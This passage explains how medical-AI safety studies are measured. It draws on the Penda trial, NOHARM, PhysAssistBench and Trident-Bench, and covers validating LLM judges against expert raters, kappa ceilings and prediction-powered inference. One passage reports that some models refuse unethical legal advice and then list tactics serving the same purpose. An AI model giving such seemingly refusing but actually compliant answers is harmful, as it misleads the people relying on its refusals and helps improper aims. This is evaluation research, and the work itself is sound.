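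Penda's figures give a rough idea of the gap between treatment errors and treatment failures. Without the tool, physicians flagged treatment errors in about 57% of visits in the earlier study, and 2.0% of patients had a treatment failure in the later trial. Even if errors had caused every failure, only about 1 in 28 flagged visits would have ended in one. If the errors that the tool prevents are as dangerous as the rest, 13% fewer errors would lower treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.7% at best. The width of the trial's interval suggests that the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of almost 40% or more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

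Researchers can learn something from linked outcome data without a trial of that size. They could take the 196 patients whose treatment failed and a random sample of 400 whose treatment did not, and ask physicians who don't know the outcomes to label the notes. If physicians flag 60% of the failures and 50% of the others, the labels weakly predict injury. If they flag both groups equally often, a fall in flagged errors is poor evidence that patients are safer. Researchers could also use the data to test whether strict or lenient raters predict failure better, and might find mistakes that the whole profession shares.

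Flagged messages cannot always be linked to their effects. Luettgau and colleagues followed their participants for two to three weeks, and about three-quarters of those who had received advice said they had acted on it. But the filter had replaced the flagged messages, so the follow-up could not measure what effect those messages would have had.

Outcomes also need interpretation. In the trial at Penda, experts had to decide what counted as a treatment failure and whether serious adverse events were related to the tool. Physicians reviewing hospital records have long disagreed on judgements of this kind. Two weeks is also too short to reveal slow injuries, such as kidney damage from a drug taken for months.

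## Automated judges checked against experts

Having experts label every output is rarely practical. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues compare each answer with a menu of about 42 possible actions. Their main analysis covers 24 AI systems, each tested on 1,100 versions of the cases, which comes to more than a million comparisons. At ten seconds each, these would take a physician over 3,000 hours.

Researchers therefore often ask experts to label only a sample. They compare the experts' labels with those of an automated judge, a language model or classifier that assigns labels in place of a human rater. If the judge agrees with the experts well enough, usually about as well as the experts agree with one another, it labels the rest. In the Penda study, physicians rated 5,666 visits, while two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated nearly 40,000.

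### Matching answers to existing labels

Some judges, such as the one in NOHARM, leave decisions about harm to experts. Physicians had already scored every action on the menu, so the judge only identifies which actions an answer recommends. One model lists the recommendations and matches them to the menu, and a second model corrects the matches. The result for each action is "fully addressed", "partially addressed" or "not addressed".

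Wu and colleagues checked this judge against 1,410 labels from three physicians. The mean weighted kappa was 0.80 between the judge and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians. Replacing the second model with one from another developer, or with a different model from the same developer, kept the judge's kappa with the physicians between 0.80 and 0.82. This is good evidence that the judge labels a treatment plan much as a physician does, but the check did not involve the physicians' harm scores, so it does not show that those scores are right.

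Kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements all go in one direction. Suppose physicians find 50 of 100 essential actions in a set of plans, and a judge finds only 40 of those 50 and no others. Kappa is 0.80, but the omission count rises from 50 to 60. This kind of error is plausible in NOHARM, whose judge is strict about actions that a plan implies but doesn't state.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a judge that follows a rubric. In its test, PhysAssistBench, a model looks up patient records and questions a simulated patient on a physician's behalf, in 324 sessions of four turns each. The judge marks every turn against several rubric items, such as whether the reported values are accurate and whether the model invented any facts. A check on one target model found 95% agreement on individual items.

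The share of items the model passed determines how far the judge's 95% agreement with human raters exceeds chance. If the model passed half the items, kappa is 0.90, but if it passed 90%, kappa is only 0.72. Disagreements also accumulate over a session. If each of the four turns had five items and disagreements were independent, the judge and a human rater would agree on all 20 items in only 36% of sessions. Not every disagreement changes a result, because a turn passes if it meets 60% of its items (or 75% under a stricter standard). But a session passes only if all four turns do, so session results are less certain than 95% agreement on items would imply.

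### Judging the answer itself

In Trident-Bench, two language models each score a reply from 1, a clear refusal of an improper request, to 5, full compliance, and Hui and colleagues average the two scores. To check these scores, human raters scored five models' replies to 25 financial prompts. The average difference per prompt between the human and automated scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.3 points, which Hui and colleagues call strong agreement.

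An average difference can hide serious mistakes. If the judges gave two of the 25 replies a 5, the human raters gave those two a 1, and they agreed on the other 23, the average difference would be 0.32. The judges would then have mistaken a refusal for full compliance in 8% of the replies. Hui and colleagues also don't say whether they used absolute differences. If they didn't, errors in opposite directions would cancel out. They also don't report how closely the human raters agreed with each other on these scores, so there is no baseline for the judges' performance.

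The choice of models probably made agreement easier. Almost any rater will give a plain refusal a 1, and the difference was 0.0 for LLaMA Guard, a model trained to reject harmful requests. The check left out FS-LLaMA, a financial model that often complied with unethical requests. It also left out law and medicine, and some legal replies are hard to score. Hui and colleagues describe models that first refuse to give unethical legal advice and then list tactics that could serve the same purpose.

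For the Penda visits, Korom and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o3 the same rating form the physicians used. The table shows kappa for agreement on whether a visit contained an error. The calculation for the last column is explained below.

| | Two physicians | GPT-4.1 and a physician | o3 and a physician | A perfect judge and a physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
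| Tests ordered | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Diagnosis | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Treatment | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Korom and colleagues conclude that both models agreed with physicians more than other physicians did. This is true of o3, though only barely for tests, but GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a physician on tests. They had chosen GPT-4.1 because it had proved to be a strong judge of health-related answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of health conversations. Its result on tests shows why researchers need to recheck a judge that performed well on one task before using it on another.

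### The ceiling that expert disagreement sets

When experts make mistakes, even a perfect judge will disagree with them. Suppose that the judge and the experts all make independent errors and flag about the same share of outputs. Then

κ(judge, expert) = κ(judge, truth) × κ(expert, truth)

The same rule applies to two experts, so their kappa with each other is the square of one expert's kappa with the truth. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1 with the truth, so its kappa with an expert is the square root of the experts' kappa with each other. Under these assumptions, that is the highest kappa any judge could have with an expert. For treatment errors at Penda, it is √0.223, or 0.47.

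GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.35 for treatment is higher than the physicians' 0.22 but well below this ceiling. Dividing 0.346 by 0.472 gives the model a kappa of about 0.73 with the truth, compared with 0.47 for a single physician. If the assumptions hold, the model is more accurate than a single physician but still makes many mistakes. If the model and the physicians share some mistakes, these inflate the 0.35, and the model's true kappa could be much lower than 0.73.

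The usual standard, that a judge match the experts, is easier for a poor judge to meet when the experts agree less with one another. In NOHARM, a judge has to reach 0.78 to match the physicians, and the ceiling is about 0.89, so any judge that passes must be fairly accurate. For treatment at Penda, a judge needs only 0.22 to pass.

Researchers also need to measure automated judges and experts against the same reference. In the German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues, the mean kappa was 0.61 between two physicians, but 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. An automated judge with a kappa of 0.65 against the majority label would seem to outperform the physicians if its score were compared with the 0.61, although a typical physician would have scored higher against the majority.

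### Can the judge replace the experts?

A judge's agreement with experts, even if it matches their agreement with one another, shows that the judge can replace them only if two conditions hold. The judge's errors must be unrelated to the experts' errors and no more one-sided, and the sample must be drawn at random from the outputs that the judge will go on to label. NOHARM's matching task probably comes closest to meeting these conditions, because deciding whether a plan includes a blood test depends on the text and requires little medical opinion.

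Even then, the judge can stand in for only one expert, not a panel. The 108 physicians who rated the Penda visits differed in strictness, and over thousands of visits those differences partly cancel out. A single model has the same biases on every visit. Its ratings of nearly 40,000 visits give a narrow interval for the reduction in treatment errors (19% to 24% with GPT-4.1), but that interval doesn't account for a mistake the model makes every time.

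Errors that both the experts and the judge miss are the hardest problem to detect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, 50 because of obvious errors and 50 because they follow a guideline that has since changed. If the physicians and the judge both miss the change, they will flag the same 50 answers, and kappa will be 1. A safeguard that corrected the outdated advice would halve the number of harmful answers, but neither set of labels would show an improvement. A judge is especially likely to share the experts' mistakes if it uses the same reference answers, such as the German flashcards.

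An automated judge can also score high on percent agreement by favouring the more common label. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful, and physicians have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Two physicians will agree on 89% of outputs, while a program that labels every output harmless will agree with a physician on 91%.

A kappa of 0 reveals this program's bias, but kappa doesn't reveal a milder form of it. A judge that misses half of the harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one has a kappa of 0.33 with a physician, the same as between two physicians. It would report a harm rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 5%. The relative reduction in harm would still be right, unless the judge missed a larger share of the harms after the safeguard was added.

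Judges may also rate outputs that resemble their own more favourably. Suppose a safeguard rewrites answers using a model from the same family as the judge, and 10% are harmful both before and after. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful originals but only 60% of the harmful rewrites, with no false flags, the measured rate falls from 9% to 6%. The safeguard would appear to reduce harmful outputs by a third, even though the judge labelled 97.5% of all outputs correctly. Calculating the judge's agreement with experts separately for originals and rewrites would reveal that it misses more harm in the rewrites.

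Wu and colleagues checked for such favouritism by using judges from several developers. OpenAI's models still scored highest with judges from Anthropic and Google, so it is unlikely that one developer's judge produced the ranking. The judges could still prefer model-written text in general, which would matter in the randomised study, where the judge scored physicians' plans. Wu and colleagues published no separate kappa for those plans, and a physician's shorthand may be harder to match to the menu than a model's complete sentences.

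In the Penda results, the models' ratings showed larger reductions than the physicians' ratings in most categories. It can be difficult to tell whether such a difference reflects favouritism or accuracy.

| | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

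Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, may be responsible. Clinicians with the tool could revise their notes until GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, stopped flagging problems, and GPT-4.1 and o3 may simply rate that kind of note more favourably. GPT-4.1 and o3 may also have found a larger reduction because they judge more accurately than the physicians, whose false flags make a real reduction look smaller.

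Both explanations fit the table. To decide between them, researchers could ask a small panel of physicians to review visits where a model and a physician disagreed, without telling them the earlier labels or which group each visit came from. If the panel found that the model had missed more errors in the group with the tool than in the other group, favouritism would be the better explanation.

Finally, a judge that works on one model's answers may fail on another's. PhysAssistBench checked its judge on one target model, and Trident-Bench checked its judge on five of the 19 models tested. Answers that hedge, or that bury a dangerous suggestion in a long reply, can be much harder to judge than brief ones. Adding a safeguard also changes a model's answers, so a check done beforehand may not apply afterwards.

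### Correcting the judge with a small expert sample

Korom and colleagues propose that model ratings could make larger studies possible if researchers validate them against physicians on a subset of cases. The subset can do more than validate the judge. In prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers use it to correct the judge's results:

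corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + average of (expert label − judge's label) on the expert sample

A harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Each harm the judge missed therefore raises the rate, and each false flag lowers it.

Suppose an automated judge labels 10,000 outputs from before a safeguard was added and 10,000 from after, and flags 12% of the first set and 6% of the second as harmful. Experts and the judge then both label another 1,000 random outputs from each version. In the earlier sample, the judge flags 30 outputs that the experts consider harmless and misses 10 that they consider harmful. The correction is (10 − 30) / 1,000, or −2 percentage points, which lowers the estimated rate from 12% to 10%. In the later sample, the judge wrongly flags 10 and misses 20, so the correction is +1 point and the estimate rises from 6% to 7%.

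| Labels used | Before | After | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | 6% | 50% (45% to 55%) |
| Experts alone | 10% | 7% | 30% (6% to 48%) |
| Judge corrected by experts | 10% | 7% | 30% (13% to 44%) |

The judge's labels alone give a precise but wrong estimate, while the experts' labels alone give an unbiased but very uncertain estimate of what experts would say about all the outputs. The corrected estimate, which uses both, is as precise as one from about 1,800 expert labels per version, nearly twice as many as the experts provided.

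Experts label a separate sample from each version, so the correction allows for the judge making different errors before and after the safeguard. In this respect it is safer than correcting both rates with one shared sensitivity and specificity. But the samples must be random. If experts review only the outputs the judge flagged, they can remove its false alarms but can't find the harms it missed.

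The method helps little when harm is rare and the judge is mediocre. If experts consider 2% of outputs harmful and the judge disagrees with them on 5%, the corrected rate is less precise than one estimated from the experts' labels alone. Later versions of the method give the judge's labels less weight in such cases, which limits the loss of precision.

Prediction-powered inference also corrects the judge's estimates towards the experts' labels, even when those labels are wrong. If experts flag harmless outputs as harmful, those errors will still shrink the reported reduction in harmful outputs.

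Expert disagreement limits the gain in precision too, because no judge can predict an expert's random mistakes. For treatment errors at Penda, optimally combining the physicians' labels with GPT-4.1's would narrow the physicians' interval by only about 5%. Under the same assumptions as before, even a perfect judge would narrow it by only about 10%.
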